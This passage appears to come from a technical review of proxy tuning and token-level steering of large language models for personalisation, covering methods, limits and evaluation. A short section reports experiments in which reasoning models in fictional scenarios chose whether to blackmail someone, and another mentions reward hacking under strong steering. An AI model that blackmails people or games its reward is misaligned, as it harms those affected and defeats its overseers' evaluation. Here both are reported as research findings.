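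Intermediate proxy tuning uses an intermediate model to guide the tuning of the small one, without using the large model during training. The idea seems to be that a small model tuned with help from one stronger model will also work with another. Compared with ordinary proxy tuning, this raised accuracy by up to 5 percent and lowered perplexity by up to 6 points on tests of language modelling, topic classification and question answering. Typical gains may be much smaller. How well the method works probably also depends on how closely the intermediate model resembles the large one. If the two have different gaps in their knowledge, the small model may learn to correct mistakes that the large model doesn't make.

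### Choosing the strength at each token

A fixed steering strength treats every token alike, even though the small model's advice may help with one and harm the next. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, choose β afresh at each token, a method they call dynamic logits fusion. Their software tries up to 20 values, generally between 0 and 2, and picks the one that minimises

[KL(T ‖ P_L) − KL(P+ ‖ P-)]² + [KL(P_L ‖ T) − KL(P- ‖ P+)]²,

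where T is the target distribution at that β. This moves the large model's probabilities about as far as tuning moved the small model's.

When a tuned 7B model steered Llama 2 13B, choosing β at each token instead of fixing it at 1 raised the average score on five tests from 44.4 to 46.1. The tuned 7B model alone scored 44.1. Choosing β at each token took about 5 percent longer than ordinary proxy-tuning, and both methods took more than 2.5 times as long as a directly tuned 13B model.

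Fan and colleagues' method closed 90 percent of the gap between the untuned model's score of 29.9 and the directly tuned model's 47.8, compared with 81 percent for steering at a fixed strength and 80 percent for the 7B model alone. They report closing 96.4 percent of the gap, but that figure is the steered score divided by the directly tuned score, which ignores the untuned model's starting score.

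The correction matters more for a weaker small model. With a 1.1B model called TinyLlama, the reported 72.9 percent falls to about 25. Steering with TinyLlama also made the large model worse on two of the five tests:

| Test | 13B, untuned | TinyLlama, tuned | Fixed strength | Strength chosen at each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 29.0 | 31.5 | 37.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.3 | 37.3 | 39.9 | 48.3 |
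| TriviaQA | 36.4 | 33.7 | 48.7 | 53.8 |

Choosing the strength at each token reduced the damage but didn't remove it. The rule controls how far the probabilities move, but not whether they move in the right direction. In the two-answer example, it would set β to about 0.84, and the right answer would still get a probability of only 25 percent.

Azim, Rahman and Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Weighted Proxy Tuning*, also replace fixed weights with changing ones, in models that write captions for images.

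### A reward that outlives the large model

Users also have to repeat their tuning whenever a new large model replaces the old one. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Portable Reward Tuning* by training a single network, r, that gives every token a reward. During training, they add r to the log probabilities of a small base model and adjust r until the total fits the training answers. They can then add the same r to another model.

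The reward replaces log(P+/P-) in the steering formula, so the user runs one small network alongside the large model instead of two. Training the reward with the large model as its base would make this close to a one-network version of consistent proxy tuning. Training it with a small base makes it reusable, but again risks a mismatch between the small and large models.

Accuracy on arithmetic and instruction-following tests was comparable to the usual pair's. When a reward trained on Llama 2 7B steered the 13B model, generation took 27.8 milliseconds per token, compared with 39.8 for the pair and 26.0 for the 13B model alone. The reduction was much smaller when a 1B model steered Llama 3 8B, from 24.4 milliseconds to 22.7.

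Chijiwa and colleagues also prove that applying the same reward to two base models gives similar results if the models' probabilities are close enough. If the KL divergence between the base models is at most ε, the divergence between the steered versions is at most of order √ε. But the constant in this bound grows with the ratio of the highest exponential reward to the average one, and a single rare token with a very high reward can make that ratio enormous. The theorem therefore guarantees little for two models that differ substantially.

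On code, the steered Falcon3 7B and 10B models scored lower than the same models without steering. Chijiwa and colleagues think this happened because training had hardly improved the 1B model's coding, so the reward was mostly noise.

### When the vocabularies differ

All these repairs require both models to use the same vocabulary, but models from different developers usually split text into tokens differently. The large model might have a single token for "tofu", while the small model writes it as "to" followed by "fu". The ratio P+/P- then has no entry for "tofu".

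A simple solution is to match tokens that are spelled the same in both vocabularies and leave the rest unsteered. In this case, "tofu" would get no boost. A worse problem is that tokens with the same spelling may play different roles. The vegetarian note would raise the small model's probability for "to" because "tofu" begins that way, but the large model's "to" token might normally be just the word "to". Boosting it could produce "cook some to".

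Splitting the text into tokens differently for the large model doesn't work either. Hayase and colleagues illustrate this with OLMo2 1B, which normally treats " world" as one token. After "Hello", the model gives " world" a probability of about 0.03. If the prompt already ends in " wor", it gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005, because the training text was never split at that point.

Their solution is to convert each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, which in English is usually one letter. The software lists the token sequences that cover the text so far, where only the last token may run past the end of the text, and keeps those that the tokenizer could produce. It then groups these sequences by the byte that comes next and adds up the probabilities in each group.

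For example, suppose that the large model gives "tofu" 0.05 and "tomatoes" 0.10, and that no other likely word begins with "to". Once the reply has reached "to", the next letter is "f" with probability 0.05/0.15, or one third. The small model writes the same words as "to" plus "fu" or "matoes", so its probabilities for "f" and "m" come from its second token. All three distributions now cover the same letters, and the usual formula applies:

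| Next letter | P_L | P- | P+ | Ratio | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.82 |
| m | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The result can differ slightly from that of steering whole tokens, because the software rescales the probabilities after every letter. The software also needs the large model's full list of probabilities. Compared with ordinary tokenization, Hayase and colleagues' method adds an average of 0.72 tokens' worth of computation, while the next-best exact method adds 2.09. But generating text byte by byte requires this extra computation at every byte.

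Nudging and Lee and colleagues' KnowProxy avoid the problem by exchanging whole words or longer text.

### Evidence from different model families

The best evidence for steering across model families is Hayase and colleagues' arithmetic test, in which a pair of 1B models from another family raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21 points. Nudging did much worse. All four of Gan and colleagues' mixed-family pairs scored well below directly tuned models.

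*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) used small models to adjust how much a large model relies on information in its prompt. The method also worked on black-box models from other families. The small model's size mattered more than its family. Small models of 0.5B and 1.5B had little effect on a 72B model, but a 3B model had as much effect as a 7B one.

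There is less evidence for personal profiles, because the main results of CoSteer and SpecSteer come from pairs in which both models have the same developer. Even these pairs may work for one kind of preference and fail for another. The Llama pair worked well for "creative" answers in CoSteer but made Reddit posts worse in SpecSteer. Qwen3 0.6B helped little with CoSteer's one-line preferences but helped with all three of SpecSteer's writing tasks.

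### Checking a pair before relying on it

A user can find most of these problems with a few tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. Run both tokenizers on some typical text and compare the results. If the tokens differ, the user needs byte-level sampling or a method that exchanges text.
2. Check that the informed small model reflects the preference better than the plain one when each writes alone. This test would have given warning of the Falcon3 failure.
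3. Record the normaliser, Z, at β = 1 while the steered model writes. Values far from 1, such as the 2 in the two-answer example, show that the large model and the plain small model disagree about tokens the preference affects. A value near 1 doesn't prove that they match.
4. Compare the steered model with the large model alone and the informed small model alone, on prompts like the ones it will actually receive. It should beat both.
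5. Try several steering strengths, including 0, and test the best one on new prompts. If 0 wins, the user should leave the large model unsteered.

The fourth test needs a large sample if the gain is small. Suppose that on 15 percent of questions, either the steered model or its closest rival is right, but not both. The user would then need about 1,000 questions to distinguish a 2.4-point gain, the size of He and colleagues' improvement, from chance.

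## Limits that apply to every version

These checks can rule out a bad pair, but the method itself has some limits even when the small and large models match well.

### How far the ratio can raise a token

P+ can't exceed 1, so the probability ratio can't exceed 1/P-. If the plain small model gives a word a probability of 0.05, the ratio is at most 20. If the large model gives the same word a probability of 0.001, steering can raise it to at most 0.02 before rescaling, however strongly the user's profile favours the word.

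Rescaling can raise the word's probability further, because an informed small model that gives one word more probability gives the others less. The table shows the result for this word if the probabilities of all the other words fall by the same proportion.

| P+ | Ratio | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 1.9% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 15% | 97% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 65% | over 99.9% |

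At β = 1, a small model that is 90 percent sure of a word gets it into only about one reply in seven.

The limit matters most when the plain small model gives a word a fairly high probability and the large model doesn't. If both give it a very low probability, the ratio can be much larger. For example, both models might give the name of a user's pharmacy a probability of one in a million without the private profile that contains it. If the small model gives the name a probability (P+) of 0.9 with the profile, the ratio is 900,000 and the name's target probability is also 0.9. This is how the steered Llama 2 models in Liu, Han and colleagues' experiments could learn to write four hash marks before nearly every arithmetic answer.

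The same freedom can cause errors, because P_L/P- can be very large for improbable tokens, as in SpecSteer's list of 32. Mitchell and colleagues tested a version that applied this factor only to the informed small model's most likely tokens and left the others at their P+ values before rescaling. When the likely tokens covered 95 percent of the probability, factual errors fell from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but at 90 percent they rose to 0.352. Helpfulness hardly changed. Improbable tokens therefore don't seem to have been a serious problem for Llama 2 at β = 1.

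Accidental ratios could become a problem at higher strengths. Raising β from 1 to 2 lifts the maximum boost in the first example from 20 to 400, but it also squares every accidental ratio. Suppose the original dinner example also included a nonsensical token with a large-model probability of one in 100,000 and an accidental ratio of 30. Its share of the target would be 0.04 percent at β = 1, 0.6 percent at 2, 4 percent at 3 and 20 percent at 4.

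### Choosing a word before seeing where it leads

Now the vegetarian asks where to eat, and the large model is equally likely to suggest an "Indian" or a "Texan" restaurant. It then recommends a meatless dish 90 percent of the time after "Indian" and 10 percent after "Texan". The plain small model has little information about either cuisine, so it gives a meatless dish a probability of 0.5 in both cases. The vegetarian note raises this to 0.9, so the ratio is 1.8 for a meatless dish and 0.2 for a meat dish. The ratio is 1 for both "Indian" and "Texan".

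| Method | "Indian" chosen | Meatless dish recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 50% | 50% |
| Token by token, β = 1 | 50% | 74% |
| Whole replies, β = 1 | 82% | 90% |
| Token by token, β = 2 | 50% | 95% |
| Whole replies, β = 2 | 89% | 99% |

Token-by-token steering chooses the restaurant before any ratio favours one. If it chooses "Texan", steering at β = 1 can raise the chance of a meatless dish only from 10 to 50 percent. A higher β improves the choice of dish but still sends half the users to the Texan restaurant. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) makes the related point that raising a single model's probabilities to a power for whole sequences generally differs from doing so token by token, because the whole-sequence version depends on the possible continuations.

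Reweighting whole replies multiplies each reply's probability by all its ratios and rescales only once. The average product is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64 for replies that begin with "Indian", and 0.36 for those that begin with "Texan". These averages turn the even split into 82 to 18. To get the same result one token at a time, the software would have to multiply each token's usual score, P_L·R^β, by

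V = the average product of all later ratios, each raised to the power β, if the large model wrote the rest.

The small pair does provide some look-ahead. If the informed small model had learned that Indian restaurants usually serve meatless dishes, it would have favoured "Indian" from the start. If the large model were identical to the plain small model and β were 1, V would be 1 everywhere and the two methods would agree. The problem arises when the large model would continue differently from the plain small model, or when β isn't 1.

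Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, measured a similar gap. They trained copies of a 0.6B Qwen3 model on different rewards, then combined the copies' log ratios to predict the result of training on a mixture of those rewards. For replies of up to 96 tokens, the KL divergence between token-by-token and whole-reply reweighting ranged from 0.62 to 2.72 and grew as they combined more models. But switching to whole-reply reweighting changed the average reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations, and it moved the output further from that of a directly trained model in all six settings.

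This suggests that the gap can be harmless, but all the models in that test started from the same base. The gap could be wider if the large model continues text differently from the small ones. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) also found little benefit from a whole-sequence correction when combining several lines of reasoning from one 8B model. On programming problems, the correction mostly changed the surface form of the answers.

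### Estimating what follows

One way to estimate V is to sample several continuations of each candidate token from the large model and average their products of ratios. In the restaurant example, ten continuations per opening would give estimates of about 1.64 and 0.36, each with a standard error of 0.15, which is precise enough to tell the two openings apart.

Longer replies need many more sampled continuations because the product varies more. If the product's logarithm follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about 43 continuations give a relative standard error of 20 percent. If the standard deviation is 2, the same accuracy takes about 1,340. Doubling β doubles this standard deviation, so look-ahead needs many more continuations when steering is stronger, and a user of a remote model would have to pay for each one.

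*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by sampling continuations only where they seem most useful. Its software extends several partial replies at once, copies those with high rewards and drops others. When it has duplicates with low rewards, it rewrites their latest sections and compares sampled continuations to decide whether to keep the changes. With Qwen2.5 7B, the method solved 87.8 percent of the problems on HumanEval, a programming test, and 78.4 percent on MATH500. The rewards and the search also affect these scores, so they don't show how much the look-ahead adds. Geuter and colleagues' method also searches, but it compares candidates only up to the end of the current step, except for whatever its reward model can predict about the rest.

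Another approach is to train a network to estimate V, so that the software doesn't have to sample continuations while writing. *Merge and Guide* (2025) uses a value model for this instead of an ordinary reward model, because reward models learn from complete replies and don't account for what a partial reply may lead to. A common way to train a value model is to label every partial reply with the final reward of the reply it came from. These labels are noisy because the same opening can lead to good and bad replies. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* instead trains the network so that its predictions match the final reward in aggregate rather than individually.

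Small errors in these estimates can add up over a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two allowed letters that should be equally likely. If the value estimate is 10 percent too high whenever the last letter is "a", the software chooses "a" 52.4 percent of the time. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is then about 0.19 for a text of 100 letters and 0.55 for one of 1,000.

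Their remedy is backtracking, in which the software may add or erase text at each step, depending on the estimated values. They prove that, for a broad class of errors, this prevents accuracy from getting worse as the text gets longer. Backtracking also helps when useful information arrives one token late, as in the restaurant example. The normaliser for the next token is 0.36 after "Texan" and 1.64 after "Indian". If the software always kept "Indian" but kept "Texan" 22 percent of the time, and otherwise chose again, it would get the correct 82 to 18 split. This would require a large model that can return to an earlier point in its reply.

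### What the small pair doesn't know

Better look-ahead can't add knowledge that the small pair lacks. Suppose the private profile mentions a nut allergy. The large model has learned that marzipan contains almonds, but its input doesn't include the allergy. The small model's input does, but the small model may not connect the allergy with marzipan. The ratio for "marzipan" is then close to 1, and steering has almost no effect. The two models together have the information needed to conclude that marzipan is unsafe, but multiplying their probabilities doesn't produce that conclusion.

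The ratio also passes on the small model's mistakes, as the mismatched pairs showed, and increasing β amplifies them. Hamidieh and colleagues tested whether greater strength can make up for missing knowledge. They left out one trained model at a time and tried to reproduce it by combining the others. Before generating any text, they measured coverage, their term for how much of the missing model's reward the others' log ratios could explain.

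A prediction failed if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and ended no closer to the missing model than the untrained model was. This happened in 3 of 23 cases with high coverage and 15 of 27 with low coverage. Increasing the strength helped less when coverage was low, and sometimes moved the output further from the missing model. Even choosing the best strength with hindsight didn't close the gap. By the same reasoning, raising β won't make a pair tuned for politeness produce brief replies unless polite replies also tend to be brief.

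### How long an inserted token lasts

Replacing a token avoids the limit on the ratio, since software can insert any word regardless of its probability. But the large model still writes what follows, and because it doesn't have the user's profile, it may return to what it would have written otherwise. After the software inserts "tofu", for example, the large model could still suggest cooking it in chicken stock.

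The closest evidence comes from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), which interrupted the written reasoning of nine open models with wrong steps, false facts or irrelevant text. The models still usually reached the right answer. Expressions of doubt, such as "Wait", became more common after the interruption but returned to their normal rate within about five sentences. However, a false mathematical fact made the remaining reasoning 11 to 66 percent longer in eight of the nine models. The test favoured recovery because it used only problems that every model had already solved.

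A change of style lasted longer. When another model rewrote all the reasoning so far to sound more assertive, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell from the usual 15.3 percent to 6.8 percent, and it was still only 7.6 percent in the text the original model wrote afterwards. The rewriting also caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, even though it was meant to preserve the content.

Whether a change lasts may also depend on how natural it is for the model. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) put reasoning models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing, then inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. These had little effect on the final decision when they were written by people, by other models or by the same model in another context. Sentences with similar meanings that the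 model itself generated at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

However, the foreign sentences often changed the text immediately after them. In the blackmail test, they shifted the model's plan 62 to 65 percent of the time, almost as often as the model's own sentences did (67 percent). A user who checks only the next sentence could therefore overestimate a replacement's effect.

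Small, natural changes can add up. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a 14B model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer. They then removed the hint but kept part of the reasoning the model had written while it could see the hint. The more of this reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and usually no single sentence was responsible. This resembles steering with a private profile, because hidden information influences many word choices and the text then influences a model that can't see that information. The result suggests reweighting many tokens could have a more lasting effect than inserting one unlikely word, although the experiment didn't compare the two.

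Replacing a single token can sometimes lead to a very different outcome. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) looks for these "forking tokens". High uncertainty isn't enough to identify them. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that many uncertain positions involve choices between near-equivalents, such as "company" and "company's". It identifies the important positions by generating several continuations from each alternative, which reintroduces the extra computation of look-ahead.

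### From style to tool calls

Style is the easiest target for these methods, because it depends on many small choices and tends to persist once set. Experiments support this for tone and wording. Hamidieh and colleagues also controlled length token by token, even though it depends on the reply as a whole. They combined two 0.6B models, one trained to solve mathematics problems and the other to write shorter solutions. For three mixtures of these aims, the result was within 1.3 percentage points of a directly trained model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The trained models had presumably learned which early choices lead to short solutions, so their ratios already included some look-ahead. They did not test whether this would carry over to a much larger model.

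The news test on GPT-3.5 showed that a pair of small models can help a large model choose among listed answers to factual questions. Longer factual replies are harder because the small models have to identify every relevant fact and the large model's continuation has to be consistent with those facts. A replacement can supply a private fact, but the large model may treat it as an error. The experiments with false facts make this plausible, though they didn't test true facts that looked wrong.

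Plans are harder to change with a single edit. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail tests, planning statements often reappeared after the researchers removed them, but keeping them out of the later reasoning had a relatively large effect on the decision. This implies that steering software should watch for the old plan throughout the reply instead of changing it once, and that look-ahead matters most when the model first commits to a plan, before the small pair's ratios favour any particular wording.

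After hidden reasoning, the large model may give the user's preferred choice a probability of only 0.001 when it begins its answer, as in the first example. Steering could still change the chosen word, but the explanation that follows might support the large model's original choice. This is an inference from how the formula works and from the experiments on visible reasoning.

Hamidieh and colleagues also tested tool calls, in which a model writes a structured instruction for other software to carry out. They combined two versions of a 1.7B model, one trained to make correct calls and the other to reason briefly first. Three of the four mixtures matched the full reward gain of a directly trained model. This result shows that token-level steering can work for tool calls when the small models have learned the task, but not that a small pair can safely steer a much larger model's calls.

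Steering is riskier in tool calls than in ordinary text because the software may act on an error before the model can correct it. If steering introduced errors independently at 1 percent of tokens, about 18 percent of 20-token calls would contain at least one. A safer design would steer the text in which the model decides what to do, leave the call unsteered, and check private details such as an address or a recipient on the user's device before sending the call.

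## Do the measurements show that users get what they prefer?

Tests of token-level steering have rarely asked users whether they liked the results. Researchers instead chose something they could score and treated it as the preference:

| Test | What counted as the preference | Where the preference came from | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSteer, ordinary questions | A creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answer | A one-line statement | Reward model |
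| CoSteer, Cogenesis | Fit with an invented person | A profile and past writing | GPT-4o as judge |
| CoSteer and SpecSteer, LongLaMP | Resemblance to what the user wrote | Past writing | Word overlap |
| Reward-shifted sampling | General helpfulness and harmlessness | Many people's choices between replies | Reward model |

Only the first test used a preference stated in words. In the two writing tests, the small model had to infer most of the preference from the user's history. Reward-shifted sampling didn't target any particular user's preference.

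Research on personalisation often lacks studies with real users. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 personalisation papers from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, and found that only two included studies with real end users.

### Overlap with the user's own text

ROUGE-1, the word-overlap score, misses synonyms. If a user wrote "the strap broke after a week" in a product review, a model's "the band snapped within days" would match only one word, although the user might be happy with either version. The measure also treats the user's own text as the best possible reply. Balepur and colleagues point out that this assumes a model can't write something the user would like better.

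Measures of overlap can also give opposite results. When the Llama pair wrote reviews in *CoSteer*, steering lowered ROUGE-1 from 34.6 to 31.7 but raised METEOR, which also counts synonyms as matches, from 22.1 to 24.6.

To check these measures, the CoSteer team had five PhD candidates rate texts for ten items from each LongLaMP task on a scale from 1 to 5. Each cell shows the rating for overall quality, then personalisation.

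| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model with profile | 3.95 / 3.85 | 3.70 / 3.75 | 3.35 / 3.50 |
| Large model alone | 4.30 / 3.80 | 4.15 / 3.40 | 3.95 / 3.55 |
| Steered large model | 4.30 / 3.90 | 3.90 / 3.80 | 4.10 / 4.15 |
| Large model with profile | 4.45 / 4.00 | 4.30 / 4.05 | 4.15 / 4.25 |

Steering made the reviews more personal but worse overall, even though it raised their ROUGE-1 scores in four of the five model pairs. The raters saw the largest gain in personalisation on Reddit posts, where ROUGE-1 fell in three of the five pairs. This suggests ROUGE-1 is a poor guide to both personalisation and overall quality. However, the test covered only 30 items, and the raters judged texts written for other people.

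### Scores from a reward model

A reward model's score depends heavily on how researchers set up the scoring. *CoSteer* and *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) both used the reward model ArmoRM to score answers from Llama 3.1 8B on the same four datasets. Asking Llama to be creative raised its average score from 0.70 to 0.89 in *CoSteer*, but only from 0.33 to 0.34 in *T-POP*. The prompts or the scoring inputs must have differed. GPT-4o judged *T-POP*'s prompted answers more creative than the unprompted ones 96 percent of the time, so the instruction did change the answers.

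T-POP also provides a common benchmark for several methods that need fuller access to the large model. Linear Alignment runs the large model with and without the preference in its prompt, then amplifies the difference. Amulet adjusts the large model's probabilities over several rounds at each token, and CoSteer adapted its 20-round update from Amulet. Linear Alignment and Amulet both need the large model's full probabilities, and both require the user to reveal the preference to the provider.

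T-POP itself learns the preference from feedback. It writes two answers to each request, asks which is better, and uses the choices to train a small network that estimates a reward r. It then picks the token with the highest value of

P_L(x) + ω · r(x),

where ω sets the strength. The table averages the results for the four one-word preferences. GPT-4o compared each method's answers with those of the same model without any instruction, and the win rates leave out one of the four datasets.

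| Method | Mistral 7B: reward | Win rate | Qwen2 7B: reward | Win rate | Llama 3.1 8B: reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference in the prompt | 0.365 | 87% | 0.380 | 89% | 0.365 | 90% |
| Linear Alignment | 0.410 | 92% | 0.410 | 90% | 0.435 | 95% |
| Amulet | 0.415 | 85% | 0.410 | 89% | 0.533 | 95% |
| T-POP | 0.498 | 95% | 0.525 | 94% | 0.535 | 94% |

Amulet scores higher than a plain instruction on all three models when the reward model rates the answers, but only on Llama when GPT-4o judges them. For concise answers from Mistral, Amulet had the higher reward (0.51 against 0.45) but a much lower win rate (72 against 87 percent). T-POP did well on both measures, but GPT-4o also simulated the user whose feedback trained T-POP. Qu and colleagues report that T-POP kept its high win rates when other models judged the answers. A real user would still have to compare about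 20 pairs of answers to get most of the benefit, but could write an instruction in one sentence.

Steering too strongly towards a reward can also lower quality. T-POP's scores were highest at ω = 1 and fell at 2 and 5. Qu and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which text satisfies the learned reward but becomes less coherent. They could detect it because the scores came from ArmoRM, which was separate from the network they were optimising. If that network had also provided the final scores, stronger steering would probably have appeared to keep improving the text. The reward-shifted experiments had less protection against this problem because the reward model and the small models learned from the same preference data.

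### A language model as judge

Language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers and whichever answer comes first. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) controls for this by randomising the order and requiring answers of similar length. The length requirement works for a preference such as "uplifting", but for "concise" or "verbose" it would remove the difference being tested. For those preferences, it is better to count the words and judge quality separately.

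The best evidence for automatic judges comes from *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026). Nine computer science graduate students made 419 comparisons of replies to a user with a given profile, and a language model agreed with their majority choice 90 percent of the time. But the students, like the model, were judging which reply suited a description of someone else, which is easier than predicting what a particular person wants.

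Other studies found weaker agreement. In *Puda* (2026), the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and the average scores of eight people was 0.45 to 0.53, depending on the quality being rated. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), pairs of automatic judges gave the same verdict on 77 percent of comparisons with personalised prompts, but agreement was only 0.34 on a scale that corrects for chance. Personalising the prompts also often changed which model the judges preferred, while neutral rewording mostly didn't. The choice of judge can affect results as much as the choice of method. In *PREFINE* (2025), a study of personalised stories, switching judges changed a win rate by 5.6 percentage points.

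Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, compared ordinary replies with replies from five recent models whose prompts included relevant facts about a user. Three hired raters judged 54.6 percent of the personalised replies no better than the ordinary ones. All the automatic judges gave higher scores than the raters did, and the best judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.37 with the raters' scores. Reward models trained on the human ratings reached a correlation of about 0.3.

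The human raters' correlation with one another was only 0.33, which makes these correlations less damning. People disagree about personalisation, so no judge could match them all. The inflated scores are a more serious problem. Several open-weight judges scored replies higher for mentioning a fact about the user, such as an interest in machine learning, while the human raters hardly cared. This bias could inflate steering's scores, since steering raises the probability of words associated with the profile. Zhang and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o, the judge for Cogenesis, but the newer GPT-5.4 showed little sign of the bias.

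Balepur and colleagues came closest to testing whether judges can predict users' own opinions. They built an assistant that writes research reports tailored to a scientist's interests, and 21 researchers used it for their own questions. The researchers were satisfied with 73 percent of its output. Four language-model judges, given the same material and six examples, then tried to predict which items each researcher had disliked. The researchers had liked two-thirds of the test items, so always guessing "liked" would be right 67 percent of the time. None of the judges did significantly better.

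The assistant also suggested ways to tailor each report. For simulated users, an automatic judge preferred personalised suggestions to generic ones 91 to 95 percent of the time. Five students in an early trial liked the two kinds about equally. Research reports differ from emails and reviews, but these results are a reason not to treat a judge's preferences as the user's.

### Telling the large model the preference

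The simplest alternative to steering is to put the preference or profile in the large model's prompt. *CoSteer* includes this comparison but treats it as an approximate upper limit, since the method exposes private data. Its main table has 15 scores for each model pair:

| Large and small model | Prompted large model scored higher | Steered model scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B | 14 | 1 |
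| Qwen2.5 32B and 7B | 6 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B and 0.6B | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 14 | 1 |
| Total | 59 | 16 |

The prompted model won 59 of the 75 comparisons. More than half of steering's wins came from the pair with the largest small model, which had 7B parameters. The human raters also rated the prompted model higher than the steered one for quality and personalisation on all three tasks.

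Prompting doesn't always improve replies, however. Zhang and colleagues tested replies personalised by prompting, and more than half were no better than ordinary ones. Using the large model without personalisation is therefore also worth considering.

Steering is easiest to justify when the preference is private. This applies to profiles and past writing, since few people need to hide a wish for concise answers. Even then, the user may be able to send a harmless part of the preference, such as "write informally and keep it short", and keep the rest on the device. Lv and colleagues found that small models with users' histories usually did worse than a 32B model without the histories, so using only a local model isn't always a good substitute.

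Steering could also help when a model follows an instruction too weakly. The Llama pair scored 0.858 for verbosity with steering and 0.830 with the instruction in the large model's prompt. Unlike an instruction, steering has a strength setting that the user can turn up.

An instruction may also lose its influence during a long conversation. CoSteer's tests of stated preferences don't measure this, because each used a single request. Steering might not solve the problem, since the informed small model also has to keep following the preference as the conversation grows. Repeating the instruction with every request is an easier remedy to try first.

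### Preferences that are hard to state

Some people can recognise a reply they like but can't explain why. Drift, a 2025 method, learns from the replies they choose. It gives each user weights on attributes such as "formal" or "empathetic", and uses small models to turn these weights into changes in the large model's probabilities.

*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) compares Drift with two prompting methods that use the same user choices. One puts the user's whole history of choices in the prompt. The other, also called EXACT, searches a list of 42 attributes for the three that best explain each past choice. For a new request, it finds the most similar past request and adds that request's three attributes to the prompt.

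The test used PRISM, a collection of real people's choices between pairs of replies. The table shows how often each method favoured the reply the user had chosen. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Large model | History in prompt | Drift | EXACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% | 59.0% | 66.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.3% | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.8% | 56.2% | 66.4% |

A few well-chosen words in the prompt did better than changing the token probabilities. Software may therefore be able to find words for a preference that a user can't state. On a second dataset, of choices between summaries, Drift beat the history prompt on Llama and Qwen but was 5 points worse on Gemma.

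Drift's lead of 1 to 2 points on PRISM is far too small to rely on. Yu and colleagues sampled ten users three times, with about 20 choices per user, and kept a fifth of the choices for testing. Each sample had only about 40 test choices, so chance should make accuracy vary by about 8 points between samples. Yu and colleagues report standard deviations of about 1 point or less and don't explain why they are so small. The test also measured how well methods rank existing replies, and a method that ranks well may not write well.

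One person's preferences can change with the topic, which is another reason to be careful with a fixed profile. In the study, one user preferred numbered steps for a lasagne recipe but prose for advice on last-minute studying. A small model tuned on all of that user's choices might learn a compromise that suits neither request.

The evidence doesn't support a ranking of Amulet, Drift, PAD and CoPe. PAD uses a trained reward model to adjust token probabilities, but neither Qu's nor Yu's team tested it. CoPe, from *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (Bu, Jung and colleagues, 2025), trains a small set of added weights for each user, then steers towards a reward implied by that training. It improved ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, by an average of 10.57 percent on five writing tasks, but that figure can't be compared with Amulet's rewards or Drift's accuracy.

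### A test that would settle the question

A convincing test would work as follows:

1. Recruit people who will use the system, and have them bring their own requests and, where relevant, their own past writing.
2. For each request, produce replies from the steered model, the large model alone, the large model with the preference in its prompt, and the informed small model alone.
3. Show each user pairs of replies in random order, without saying which method wrote them.
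4. Ask separately which reply fits the preference better, which is better overall, and whether either contains errors.
5. Choose the steering strength on other requests before the test begins.

The test should include the prompted model even when the preference is private, since volunteers can agree to share their data for the experiment. The comparison would show how much quality other users give up by keeping their data on the device. Asking about fit and quality separately would reveal cases like the CoSteer reviews, which became more personal but worse.

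The number of comparisons depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that users really prefer the steered reply 55 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this from an even split, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the test needs

n = [1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.55 · 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

independent comparisons for each pair of methods. If the true win rate were 60 percent, about 190 would be enough. Ties provide no information about which method is better, so if users can't choose in a fifth of cases, the 780 rises to about 980.

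Several answers from one person also provide less information than the same number from different people, because each person has consistent tastes. If each user makes m comparisons and the correlation between answers from the same user is ρ, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many comparisons as it would if each came from a different user. With 20 comparisons per user and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 1.95, so the test needs about 1,500 comparisons from 76 users.

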